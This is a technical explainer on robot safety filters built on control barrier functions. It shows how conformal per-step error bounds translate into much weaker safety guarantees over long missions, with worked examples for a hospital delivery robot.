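# Forward invariance under per-step probabilistic error bounds: how the safety guarantee weakens over long operation

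## Safe sets, barrier functions and conformal error bounds

A safety filter is a program that runs between a robot's planner and its motors. Several times a second, the planner proposes a command, and the filter uses a model of the robot's motion to check whether that command would bring the robot too close to something it must not hit. If it would, the filter substitutes the nearest command that would not. Engineers have used safety filters on cars, quadrotors and walking robots. If the model's error never exceeds a known bound, the filter can allow for the worst case, and the robot stays safe for as long as it runs. But many current models are learned from data, and for these an engineer usually has only a statistical bound, which holds at any one step with a probability of, say, 95%. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so such a bound would fail at about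 1,800 of them on average.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory behind safety filters to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo found the conditions under which a system governed by a differential equation cannot leave a given set. Nagumo's condition requires only that the motion not point outwards at the set's boundary. Control barrier functions, which most safety filters now use, extend the condition to the whole interior, so that a controller can react before the system reaches the boundary.

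### The safe set and the barrier condition

Take a delivery robot that drives along hospital corridors and corrects its course ten times a second. Its state at step t, written x_t, consists of its position and heading, and its input u_t is a velocity command. One step later the state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),

where w_t stands for whatever disturbs the motion, such as a wet floor or a shifting load. Nobody knows f exactly. What the engineer has is a learned model f̂, which predicts the next state from the present state and the input.

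Let h(x) be the robot's clearance, the distance in centimetres from its outline to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value if the two overlap. The safe set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, no matter how long it runs. This is usually what "safe" means in control theory. For example, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as safe with respect to a set exactly when the set is forward invariant.

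To obtain forward invariance, the filter enforces a barrier condition at every step:

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

With γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. A smaller γ makes the robot slow down as it approaches an obstacle. If γ = 0.2 and the clearance is 50 cm, the next three clearances must be at least 40 cm, 32 cm and 25.6 cm. Cosner and colleagues point out that h can fall no faster than a geometric sequence that never drops below zero. Some older conditions did not allow h to decrease at all, which is stricter than necessary because the robot could never approach anything.

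The filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given the planner's proposed input u_nom, it selects the input u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² among those that satisfy the barrier condition. If u_nom already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. This relies on two assumptions about the robot. First, a velocity command must affect the clearance within one step. This is a reasonable simplification for a slow wheeled robot, but it fails, for example, for the altitude of a quadrotor under thrust control, where designers have to combine position and speed in h. Second, an admissible input must always exist.

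### Model error and the margin

The filter cannot evaluate h(x_{t+1}) before the robot has moved. It can only evaluate the prediction, h(f̂(x_t, u)). The error that matters is therefore the difference between the two,

E_t = h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) − h(x_{t+1}),

which is positive when the robot ends up closer to an obstacle than the model predicted. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use this quantity with negative values set to zero, under the name "barrier loss". Other designs measure the error in the state. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, who work in continuous time, bound the length of the vector f − f̂ and multiply it by the steepness of h. Measuring on h directly is less wasteful, because an error that carries the robot sideways along a wall,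 without bringing it nearer, then costs nothing.

To allow for the error, the filter tightens the barrier condition by a margin c ≥ 0:

h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t).

Substituting the definition of E_t gives h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t) + c − E_t. When E_t ≤ c, the true barrier condition therefore holds, even though the filter checks only the predicted one. If the robot starts in the safe set and E_t ≤ c at every step, it never leaves the set.

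A large margin c keeps the robot far from obstacles. When the robot stands still, its predicted clearance equals its present clearance h, so the tightened condition is h − c ≥ (1 − γ)h, or h ≥ c/γ. The filter pushes the robot away if it is any closer than that. Suppose the engineer knows that the error never exceeds c_max = 10 cm. With γ = 0.2, a margin of 10 cm keeps the robot 50 cm from every wall, so it cannot get through most doors. A margin of 3 cm keeps it 15 cm away. If errors near 10 cm are very rare, the engineer may be tempted to use the smaller margin and accept that the error will sometimes exceed it.

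### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing such a margin from data with a guarantee attached. It makes no assumption about the model and very little about the distribution of the errors. The most common version, split conformal prediction, goes back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-workers, according to Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For the robot it works as follows, with α as the miss rate the engineer is willing to accept:

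1. Fit the model f̂ on one part of the recorded driving data.
2. On the other part, a calibration set of n steps that played no role in the fitting, compute the error E for each step.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the margin c, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

The guarantee, known as marginal coverage, is that a new error E_new satisfies

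P(E_new ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the calibration set has nine steps, whose errors, sorted from smallest to largest, are −0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.7, 2.2, 3.1 and 5.0 cm. For α = 0.2, the formula gives ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest error, 3.1 cm.

This works because, if the new error and the nine old ones all come about in the same way, the new one is equally likely to occupy any of the ten places in their sorted order. It exceeds the eighth smallest of the old errors only if it is in ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 2 in 10. A poor model f̂ produces large calibration errors and hence a large margin, but the coverage is the same. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that, without ties, the coverage exceeds the target of 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

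But small miss rates need a lot of data. With nine errors and α = 0.05, the formula selects the tenth smallest error, which does not exist, so the only valid margin is infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum for a finite margin as n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 19 calibration steps for a miss rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

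The phrase "come about in the same way" refers to the main assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. For the robot, exchangeability is plausible if the engineer picks one step at random from each of many separate drives and then asks about one random step of a further drive under the same controller. It is much less plausible for successive steps of a single drive, where a wet patch of floor affects several errors in a row. Trakas and colleagues also describe a circularity. The engineer must choose the margin before seeing the error, but the error depends on the input, and the input depends on the margin.

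Conformal margins can lose most of their coverage when the control policy changes. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) calibrated margins at a 95% level on data from one control policy in simulated tasks, including quadrotor flight, and then tested them on learned policies. The margins covered the error 94 to 96% of the time on fresh runs of the original policy. On the learned policies, median coverage was 31% for one quadrotor tracking task, and the worst case across the quadrotor tasks was 3%. They attributed the shortfall to the data used to fit the model. The original policy's inputs depended almost entirely on the state, so the model could not separate the effect of the inputs from that of the state, and it got the sign of one motor's effect wrong. Deliberately varying the inputs during data collection brought coverage back to between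 88 and 96%, but the conformal calculation alone had not revealed the problem.

Even when exchangeability holds, the coverage statement is an average over both situations and calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and always covered, the other making up 10% and never covered; the overall coverage is a correct 90%. In the same way, a robot's margin could always hold in open corridor but fail at every doorway, where the clearance is small. The average over calibration sets matters because an engineer calibrates once and then keeps the resulting margin, whose true coverage may be above or below 1 − α. For independent errors with a continuous distribution, this true coverage follows a beta distribution. In the nine-step example its mean is 80%, but about one calibration set in five would give a margin with true coverage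 under 70%. With 1,000 calibration steps and α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical range of 88 to 92%.

A miss rate is marginal if it holds only on such an average. It is conditional if, at every step t,

P(E_t > c | everything that has happened up to the choice of u_t) ≤ α.

The conditional version is much stronger, and split conformal prediction does not supply it.

### Misses, exits and missions

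A miss is a step at which the error exceeds the margin, E_t > c. An exit is the first step at which the state leaves the safe set, h(x_t) < 0. Many misses do not cause an exit.

Suppose the robot has a clearance of 50 cm, with γ = 0.2 and c = 3.1 cm. The filter requires a predicted clearance of at least 40 + 3.1 = 43.1 cm. If the prediction is exactly that and the error turns out to be 5 cm, the robot ends up with a clearance of 38.1 cm. This is a miss, and the barrier condition has failed by 1.9 cm, but the robot is nowhere near the wall. At a clearance of 2 cm the filter requires a prediction of only 4.7 cm, and the same 5 cm error means a collision. In general, if the prediction exceeds the filter's requirement by a surplus s_t ≥ 0, a robot in the safe set leaves it at step t precisely when

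E_t > c + s_t + (1 − γ)·h(x_t).

Kushwaha and Biron similarly point out that an error beyond the margin breaks the barrier condition only if it also uses up the surplus. A policy that rarely comes near its limits can therefore be safe even with poor coverage, but one that operates along the boundary needs coverage at almost every step.

The other distinction is between a step and a mission. A mission is one uninterrupted run of the controller over T steps; for the hospital robot, a ten-minute delivery has T = 6,000. What a hospital would want to know is the probability of an exit at any point in that run,

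P(h(x_t) < 0 for some t ≤ T),

and it might set a mission failure budget δ, the largest value of this probability it will accept. Many published guarantees concern a single step instead. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, for example, require that the next state be safe with probability at least 1 − α. A reader who takes the α in such a statement for the risk of the whole run will be badly misled.

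The notation can be confusing because α is a miss rate in some papers and describes how fast the barrier may decay in others. Cosner and colleagues write the barrier condition as h(x_{t+1}) ≥ α·h(x_t), so their α equals 1 − γ, and a value of 0.99 is cautious. A miss rate of 0.99 would mean that the margin might fail almost every time. Ames and colleagues use α for a function of h.

| Source | Symbol for barrier decay | Symbol for miss rate |
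|---|---|---|
| Ames and colleagues | α (a function) | none |
| Cosner and colleagues | α (equal to 1 − γ) | none |
| Lindemann and colleagues | none | δ |
| Hsu and Tsukamoto | γ (continuous time) | δ |
| Kushwaha and Biron | η | α |
| Zhou and colleagues | γ | α |
| Trakas and colleagues | γ | α |

The letter δ also has several meanings. It can denote a miss rate, but Trakas and colleagues use it for the probability of ever certifying a bad margin, and Cosner and colleagues use it for an offset in the expected value of h. From here on, γ is always the decay parameter of the barrier condition, α the miss rate at one step, c the margin, T the number of steps in a mission and δ the mission failure budget.

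The problem is to find the probability that the robot stays in the safe set for T steps, given that the error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − α at each step.

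## Why a bounded error gives safety for all time

Suppose the engineer of the hospital robot knows that the error never exceeds 10 cm, and sets the margin c to 10 cm. If the filter can always find an input that meets the tightened condition, the robot stays in the safe set however long it drives.

### The induction

When the error stays within the margin, the tightened condition implies the true barrier condition,

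h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t).

If h(x_t) ≥ 0, the right-hand side is also at least zero, because γ is at most 1. A robot in the safe set at step t is therefore still in it at step t + 1. Since the robot starts in the safe set, by induction it stays there at every later step.

Chaining the inequalities gives h(x_t) ≥ (1 − γ)^t·h(x_0), which is never negative. The proof does not depend on the mission length T, so the guarantee does not weaken as the number of steps grows.

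The guarantee also holds regardless of how the errors arise. They can be independent, all point towards the wall for an hour, or come from an adversary who knows exactly how the filter works, and they need not be exchangeable. The guarantee still holds under the circularity that Trakas and colleagues describe, where the error depends on the margin, as long as c bounds the error for every input the filter might select with that margin.

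### From barrier certificates to robust barrier functions

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) gives an earlier, continuous-time version of this argument. Its method proves a system safe without computing every state the system could reach. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is positive on the unsafe states and at most zero on the starting states. Wherever B = 0, it must not increase under any disturbance from a given set. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never enter the unsafe region. B plays the same role as h, with the opposite sign.

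A certificate checks a system whose controller already exists. Control barrier functions turned the certificate into a rule for choosing inputs, and robust control barrier functions extended that rule to systems with disturbances. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Jankovic for the robust version. A practical need for it arose on the Robotarium, a testbed where outside users run experiments on groups of robots. When robots collided, an operator had to flag the experiment by hand for a rerun, according to *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019).

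*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to disturbances. One enforces the barrier condition against the worst disturbance in a bounded set, as the margin c does. The other, input-to-state safety, allows disturbances to push the system somewhat outside the safe set and calculates how far.

### Input-to-state safety

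Here the filter enforces the plain barrier condition, without a margin. If the error never exceeds e, then

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t) − e,

and applying this t times gives

h(x_t) ≥ (1 − γ)^t·h(x_0) − e·[1 + (1 − γ) + … + (1 − γ)^{t−1}].

The sum in brackets is a geometric series that never exceeds 1/γ, so a system that starts in the safe set always keeps h ≥ −e/γ. The larger set of states where h ≥ −e/γ is forward invariant because, from its edge, the next value of h is at least −(1 − γ)·e/γ − e, which equals −e/γ. This guarantee also doesn't depend on time, but it covers the larger set instead of the original safe set. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define input-to-state safety in continuous time by the invariance of such an enlarged set, and Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, prove the discrete version.

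For the hospital robot, with e = 10 cm and γ = 0.2, the enlarged set extends to h = −50 cm, half a metre inside the wall. If the margin c is smaller than e, the bound becomes h ≥ −(e − c)/γ, so c = 3 cm would still allow h = −35 cm.

A small γ makes this much worse. In an example by Cosner and colleagues, γ = 0.01 and e = 1, so the guarantee is only h ≥ −100. h would get near that value only if the error were as large as possible, in the same direction, for hundreds of steps. Starting from zero, h would reach −63 after 100 such steps and −98 after 400. If the errors were instead independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, h in their test system would fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of about 4.

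*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap on a real truck. The truck followed a lead vehicle that braked hard, and h was the distance between the two minus the safe distance for their speeds. Under the plain barrier condition, the truck repeatedly came too close because its actual acceleration lagged behind the commands. The team then added a term that made the truck brake earlier. With a constant weight on this term, the guaranteed minimum of h was between −253 and −40 m, depending on the weight, while the lowest values they measured were between −0.45 and 22 m. The safe distance was under 30 m at the test speeds, so these guarantees did not even exclude a collision, and Alan and colleagues call them "nearly meaningless". A term that grew stronger as the truck got closer raised the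 guaranteed minimum to between −7.6 and −3.8 m.

### Where the bound comes from

The induction requires that the error never exceed c, and physical limits can guarantee this. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, it moves at most 10 cm in a tenth of a second. As long as the obstacles stand still, neither the predicted nor the actual clearance can differ from the present one by more than 10 cm, so the error is at most 20 cm. This bound needs no data, but it stays at 20 cm however accurate the model is. With γ = 0.2, it would keep a stationary robot at least a metre from every wall.

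An engineer who has a bound on the disturbance, but not on its effect on h, can get the second bound from the first with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the values of h at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Shakhesi and colleagues prove that a margin of L times the largest disturbance is enough for robust invariance. The filter can then check a single constraint instead of one for each of infinitely many possible disturbances.

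The conversion can fail if h has no such constant or if the effect of the disturbance grows with the state. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where the safe states are those with x ≤ 2. With u = 0 the system is safe, since x shrinks towards zero from any positive value. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input and the system starts at x = 2, x grows without limit, because the disturbance is multiplied by x². Setting u = −x² fixes this, and x then never exceeds 2.25.

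The third source is testing. In the truck experiments, the largest difference between commanded and actual acceleration was about 4 m/s², and Alan and colleagues set their bound slightly higher, at 4.5 m/s². This is sensible engineering, but it does not rule out a larger difference, for example on a wet road. Even if the errors are exchangeable, the largest of 999 observed errors is a conformal margin with a miss rate of 0.1%, and adding a cushion lowers that rate by an unknown amount. Unless physics also limits the error, a "worst case" taken from tests is a statistical bound, so the induction does not apply to it.

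Some error models put no bound on the error. Cosner and colleagues consider a system whose next state is the input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and whose safe states lie between −1 and 1. Even with the best input, each step has at least a 30% chance of ending outside that range.

### Whether a suitable input always exists

The proof also assumes that the filter finds an input satisfying the tightened condition at every step. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a long corridor with 30 cm of clearance on either side. With c = 10 cm and γ = 0.2, the filter requires a predicted clearance of at least 24 + 10 = 34 cm. No position in the corridor has that much clearance, so the filter has no admissible input, even though the robot could stand still and keep at least 20 cm of clearance at the next step. Raising γ to 1/3 lowers the requirement to exactly 30 cm, but also allows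 the robot to approach obstacles faster.

Limited brakes and motors cause a more serious problem. A truck moving at 60 km/h, 5 m behind a stationary car, has not hit it yet, but no input can prevent a crash. The function h must therefore exclude such states from the safe set, as Alan and colleagues did by subtracting a safe distance that depends on both speeds. The engineer needs a robust invariant set, in which every state has a permitted input that keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. The same input must work for all disturbances because the filter chooses it before the disturbance occurs.

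Finding such a set is often the hardest part of the design. Freire and colleagues name the lack of constructive methods as a main drawback of robust barrier functions. Exact reachability calculations work only for systems with few state variables, and functions learned from samples usually come without a proof. Shakhesi and colleagues fit a candidate h to sampled states and then check it with an algorithm. The algorithm divides the state space into boxes and looks for one permitted input that works throughout each box. If it finds none, it splits the box further, and it adds any state where it finds that the condition fails to the training data. The whole procedure took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and 12 for a cart balancing a pole, which has four. The check's computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

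Another approach is to build the set around a controller known to stabilise the system. Freire and colleagues use this to construct a filter that always has an admissible input. Trakas and colleagues instead assume a known c_max for which an admissible input exists at every state. When a filter has no admissible input, designers can relax the condition by the smallest amount that makes it solvable. That amount acts like an additional error, and the guarantee weakens to input-to-state safety.

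### Between steps, and after one larger error

The induction covers only the moments when the filter runs. At 1 m/s, a robot touching a wall at two successive steps could in principle have moved 5 cm into it and back in between. Subtracting 5 cm from h would prevent this. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) gives a more general solution, a stricter condition that allows for everything the system could do until the next step, so that the induction also covers the time between steps.

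A single error larger than c does not necessarily end the guarantee. If c = 10 cm and one error is 14 cm, the next clearance is at least 0.8·h(x_t) − 4 cm, so a robot that was 5 cm or more from the wall is still in the safe set. The induction can restart from that state because it requires only that the current state is safe.

If the robot was closer, it may leave the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows for continuous time that a barrier condition that also holds outside the safe set draws the state back towards it. In the discrete version, if h is −4 cm, it must rise to at least −3.2 cm at the next step and −2.56 cm at the one after. This is useful if h measures the distance to a lane marking, but not if it measures the distance to a wall, because the robot has already hit the wall when h is negative.

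### Is the worst case too cautious?

Cosner and colleagues object that worst-case methods sacrifice performance to protect against adversarial disturbances, which are uncommon in practice. The hospital robot, for example, cannot get through most doors with a 10 cm margin, which may be needed only for errors that occur once a year.

Engineers can use a smaller margin without giving up certainty. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the disturbance while the system runs and compensate for it, so the margin has to cover only the part the estimate misses. The margin can also vary, since the proof requires only that each error stay within the margin used at that step. If the robot slows to 0.2 m/s at a doorway, the physical bound on its error falls from 20 cm to 4 cm.

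But the bound must still hold at every step. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) includes a converse theorem that systems that are robustly safe in a suitable sense have a barrier function. The guarantee is therefore conservative mainly because it requires safety under every allowed disturbance, not because it uses barrier functions. Freire and colleagues note that input-to-state safety is generally less conservative, but that it tends to allow small violations, which may be unacceptable where safety is critical. Under certain conditions, a system without a robust invariant set has no chance of staying safe forever.

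Suppose the engineer nevertheless chooses a margin that the error exceeds once in a million steps. At a state where any error above the margin takes the system out of the safe set, h(x_t) ≥ 0 is then followed by h(x_{t+1}) ≥ 0 with a probability of 0.999999. The ten-minute delivery has 6,000 steps, and a year of continuous driving has about 315 million.

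## What a per-step miss rate implies for a mission

If the error can exceed the margin with probability α, a safe step guarantees that the next is safe only with probability 1 − α, and the induction holds only if all T steps succeed. With the margin that the error exceeds once in a million steps, and assuming misses are independent, the probability of no miss is 0.994 over the ten-minute delivery and about 10⁻¹³⁷ over the year of continuous driving.

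Multiplying the per-step probabilities requires less than independence, which is a strong assumption for a robot whose errors depend on the floor, the load and its own earlier decisions.

### The product bound

It is enough that the miss rate is conditional, so that it holds whatever has happened so far. Let A_t be the event that none of the first t steps is a miss. By the time the filter chooses u_t, A_t has either happened or not, so it is part of the past and the bound on the next miss applies:

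P(A_{t+1}) = P(A_t)·P(E_t ≤ c | A_t) ≥ (1 − α)·P(A_t).

Before the first step there has been no miss, so P(A_0) = 1. Applying the inequality T times gives the product bound,

P(no miss in T steps) ≥ (1 − α)^T.

A robot that starts in the safe set and has no misses cannot leave it, so its probability of staying safe for the whole mission is also at least (1 − α)^T.

Trakas and colleagues use this argument for margins that change during the run, and note that it doesn't require independence. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove a version that conditions each step on the robot having stayed in the safe set so far.

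The conditional requirement is also demanding because the probability of a miss at the next step must be at most α even when the hospital robot has just slipped on a wet patch and is likely to slip again. A fixed margin can achieve this only if it is wide enough for wet floors, which makes it wider than necessary on dry ones.

The bound cannot be improved without further information. If the probability of a miss is exactly α at every step regardless of the past, the probability of no miss is exactly (1 − α)^T. For a robot that acts ten times a second, the values are:

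| Miss rate α | Steps until the bound is below one half | Bound after 100 steps (10 s) | After 1,000 steps (100 s) | After 6,000 steps (10 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 (1.4 s) | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁴ |
| 0.01 | 69 (6.9 s) | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.001 | 693 (69 s) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 (12 min) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 (19 h) | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

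Even with a per-step miss rate of 1%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to about 50% after seven seconds. For small α, the bound is close to e^(−αT), so it depends almost entirely on αT, the expected number of misses per mission when the rate is exactly α. The bound is about 0.37 when αT = 1 and about 0.00005 when αT = 10.

### When the miss rate holds only on average

Split conformal prediction guarantees only a marginal miss rate, so the product bound can be false. The proof needs a lower bound on P(E_t ≤ c | A_t), the probability that step t is not a miss in missions with no earlier miss, but a marginal rate only limits how often step t is a miss across all missions.

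Suppose the probability of a miss is exactly α at each of the T steps. The probability of at least one miss in the mission is then at least α, since the first step alone has that probability of a miss. By the union bound, it is at most min(Tα, 1). Both bounds can be attained.

An example of the lower end is a robot that carries a badly balanced load on one delivery in 100. The load makes the robot drift so much that every step of that delivery is a miss, while the other 99 deliveries have no misses. The miss rate at each step is 1%, and the probability that a delivery has any miss is also 1%, whether the delivery lasts ten seconds or ten hours.

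The upper end occurs, for example, in a corridor with a raised strip across the floor. Each delivery takes 100 steps and crosses the strip once, at a step that is equally likely to be any of the 100. Crossing the strip always causes a miss, and nothing else does. The miss rate at each step is again 1%, but now every delivery has a miss. The product bound would give a probability of at least 0.37 that a delivery has no misses, but the true probability is zero. If a delivery has gone 99 steps without a miss, the last step is certain to be a miss, so the conditional miss rate has risen from 1% to 100%. If Tα is less than 1, the same construction works with a strip that is present in only a fraction Tα of deliveries.

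For a per-step miss rate of α = 0.01 and a delivery of T = 100 steps, the probability of at least one miss can be 1%, 63% (if the misses are independent) or 100%. The expected number of misses is one per delivery in all three cases. The 1% case is the one with badly balanced loads, where one delivery in 100 has a miss at every step and the other 99 have none.

An engineer whose calibration data consist of one random step from each of many drives cannot tell which of the three cases applies. In each case, about 1% of the recorded errors are too large, and collecting more single steps only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. To learn how misses combine within a mission, the engineer needs records of whole missions or an assumption about how the errors arise.

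In practice, wet floors and unbalanced loads tend to cluster misses in a few missions, which favours the lower end of the range. But hospitals also have obstacles that nearly every route crosses once, such as doorsills and lift thresholds, and these can spread misses across many missions, which favours the upper end.

### One margin reused at every step

The most common assumption is that all the errors, in calibration and during the mission, are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Even then, the misses are not independent, because every prediction relies on the same calibration threshold (Marques F., 2023, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*). If the calibration errors happened to be small, the margin is too small at all T steps.

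The exact probability follows from the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. The margin c is the k-th smallest of n calibration errors, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Suppose the robot has completed j steps without a miss. There are now n + j known errors, of which k + j are no larger than c: the k smallest from calibration and all j from the mission. The next error is equally likely to take any of the n + j + 1 places in the sorted order, and k + j of those places are below c. The probability that the next step is not a miss is therefore (k + j)/(n + 1 + j), and multiplying over the mission gives

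P(no miss in T steps) = ∏_{j=0}^{T−1} (k + j)/(n + 1 + j).

In the earlier example with nine calibration steps and α = 0.2, k is 8, so the factors are 8/10, 9/11, 10/12 and so on. They increase because each step without a miss is evidence that the margin is generous. After ten steps the product of these factors is 0.21, about twice the product bound of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. After 100 steps it is 0.006, while the product bound is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

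A more realistic case has n = 1,000 calibration steps, α = 0.01 and a mission of T = 1,000 steps. Then k = 991, so the margin is the tenth largest calibration error. The mission has no miss only if the ten largest of all 2,000 errors belong to the calibration set. Each does with probability of about one half, which gives roughly (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.00098. The exact value from the formula is 0.00095, about 22 times the product bound of 0.00004.

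It is so much larger because the margin's true coverage, p, varies across calibration sets, following a beta distribution. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, only the ranks of the errors matter, so one can treat the errors as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is then the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. Given p, the misses are independent, so the probability of a mission without a miss is p^T. The product formula is the average of p^T over the beta distribution.

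With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the true miss rate 1 − p has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. A lucky calibration set with a true miss rate of 0.5% gives a 0.0067 probability of completing the 1,000-step mission without a miss, and an unlucky one with 1.5% gives 0.0000003. The average of the two is 0.0033, far above the 0.00004 for a miss rate of exactly 1%, because lucky calibration sets raise the average much more than unlucky ones lower it. For independent errors, the product formula therefore never falls below (1 − α)^T.

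This helps little when an engineer has only one calibration set. For half of all calibration sets, the probability of a 1,000-step mission without a miss is below about 0.00006, and the average of 0.00095 comes mostly from a minority with unusually wide margins. Once the margin is fixed, the probability falls exponentially, as p^T, while the average over calibration sets falls more slowly. Many guarantees nevertheless use this average. Hsu and Tsukamoto, for example, describe both kinds of coverage and adopt the averaged one.

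Even with a large calibration set, the probability of completing a mission without a miss remains uncertain. Marques F. calculates that at least 1,806 calibration points are needed for the true coverage to be within one percentage point of 95% with a probability of 95%. The true miss rate could then still be anywhere between 4% and 6%. Over a ten-second mission of 100 steps, the probability of no miss is 0.017 at a 4% miss rate and 0.002 at 6%, a difference of a factor of eight.

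### The joint distribution of misses

Statisticians have studied the same problem for batches of predictions that share one calibration set. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, show that the joint distribution follows a Pólya urn. For misses alone, the urn starts with k white balls, which represent steps without a miss, and n + 1 − k black balls, which represent misses. Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After j white draws, the fraction of white balls is (k + j)/(n + 1 + j), which is the factor in the product formula. The full result uses n + 1 colours, one for each place a new error can take among the calibration errors.

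Gazin and colleagues also show that the errors need not be independent. If all n + T errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, their ranks form a random permutation, and the joint distribution of the misses depends only on n, T and the chosen rank k. As *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out, anyone can therefore simulate this distribution with uniform random numbers, whatever process produced the real data.

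However, ordinary conformal coverage needs much less than exchangeability of all n + T errors together. In the corridor with the raised strip, the error at any single step of the mission is exchangeable with calibration errors taken from separate drives, so a conformal margin has its nominal coverage at that step. But the mission's 100 errors and the calibration errors are not jointly exchangeable, because exactly one of the mission's errors comes from the strip, whereas the number of strip errors among 100 calibration steps varies. The product formula fails for this robot, even though the miss rate is correct at every step.

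Most of this literature is about the proportion of misses in a batch. As *Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking* (2025) summarises, the expected proportion is at most α and its exact distribution is known. The number of misses is beta-binomial, meaning binomial with a miss probability drawn from a beta distribution. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that the observed coverage in a finite test therefore varies more than the true coverage. In the example with n = T = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the number of misses has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.4, compared with 3.1 if the coverage were exactly 99%.

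A miss rate close to α may be of little use for a robot, although it is a good result for a weather service or a medical test that makes thousands of separate predictions. A robot that makes 6,000 predictions during a ten-minute delivery meets a 1% target exactly with 60 misses, and one miss next to a wall can be enough for a collision.

### What published filters guarantee

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, combine a barrier condition with a margin that the robot adjusts after each observed error. They use this filter in a planner that looks H steps ahead, but their main theorem covers only the next state, which must satisfy P(h(x_{t+1}) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

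For longer horizons they give a bound on the average,

(1/H)·[P(h(x_2) ≥ 0) + … + P(h(x_{H+1}) ≥ 0)] ≥ 1 − α − p,

where p = (α + η)/(Hη) and η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the margin reacts to each error. The correction p vanishes as H grows, but it is never smaller than 1/H. In most of their simulations H = 8 and α = 0.05, so the guaranteed average is below 83% for any learning rate.

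A safety guarantee that holds on average over steps also does not ensure that a whole mission is safe. Suppose every 20-step mission is unsafe at exactly one step, chosen at random. The average probability of being safe at a step is then 95%, but no mission is safe throughout. Zhou, Zhang and Luo acknowledge that the method they adapted does not guarantee coverage over the entire planning horizon.

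*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025), by the same three researchers, applies a similar margin to robots that are still learning their own dynamics. It requires the barrier condition itself to hold with probability at least 1 − α at a given step, which is slightly stronger than requiring the next state to be safe. But in both designs the rate comes from conformal prediction and is not conditional on the past, so raising 1 − α to the power T does not give a guarantee for the mission.

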